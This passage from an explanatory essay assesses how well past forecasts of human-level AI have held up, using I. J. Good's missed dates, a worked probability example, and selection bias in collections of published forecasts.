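Other short-term forecasts have done better. The 2016 survey asked experts about many separate milestones, and Levermore (2023) checked their predictions seven years later. Text generation and programming had progressed faster than the experts predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly, but they had been somewhat accurate about which areas would progress fastest. In a forecasting exercise on AI progress in 2025, participants were about right on test scores but underestimated companies' revenue, according to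 the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected it by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when AI will reach human level, so the forecasters' success does little to support the 2030 date.

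### What a failed date shows

The failure of Good's dates counts against the reasoning behind them, which was guesswork about how long it would take to build the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument for an intelligence explosion was about what would happen after that machine was built. Nobody built one between 1965 and 2000, so the argument was not tested in that period.

The failure still matters for the question of whether people can build such a machine. Suppose a reader in 1965 thought there was a 90% chance that it was possible, and a 60% chance that someone would do it by 2000 if it was. There were then three possibilities:

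- It was possible and would happen by 2000, with a chance of 54%.
- It was possible but would take longer, with a chance of 36%.
- It was impossible, with a chance of 10%.

The passing of the date eliminates only the 54%. The chance that the machine is possible falls modestly, from 90% to 36 out of 46, or 78%. The missed date should not change the reader's opinion about what the machine would do once it existed.

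Good had also claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not by 2000, and anyone who makes many such forecasts should expect nearly half to fail. But all four of his dates were too early, so he evidently underestimated the difficulty, which is a good reason to distrust his timing.

A failed prediction is more informative when its date follows from a theory. Moravec thought slow computers were the main obstacle to AI. If AI had made no progress for decades after computers reached his estimate of the brain's power, that would have been strong evidence against his theory. Instead, progress sped up soon after 2010, which fits it fairly well.

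If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil will have correctly predicted when machines would converse at a human level, but this will not show that they can keep improving themselves until 2045.

Judging a whole field by its famous forecasts can also mislead, because researchers who name a bold date are quoted more often than those who say nobody knows. The AI Impacts analysis found that people who predicted AI in public gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. People who made forecasts before 1980 probably also gave systematically earlier dates than later forecasters, but there were only six of these early forecasts.

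The collections are also biased by whose forecasts they include. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 forecasts in one collection to three sources: five early AI scientists, 18 futurists who mostly knew one another from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. People working for MIRI, which one of those futurists had co-founded, assembled the collection. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates. The dates also exclude the views of people who thought human-level AI would never arrive.

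Later events also affect which forecasts people remember. Simon's became famous largely because they failed, and writers repeat them as a warning. Kurzweil's date of 2029 gets attention now partly because it has not failed and no longer looks absurd. Published dates range over more than a century, so somebody will probably have named the right year whenever human-level AI arrives. A correct guess will be weak evidence of skill unless the person's other forecasts were also good.
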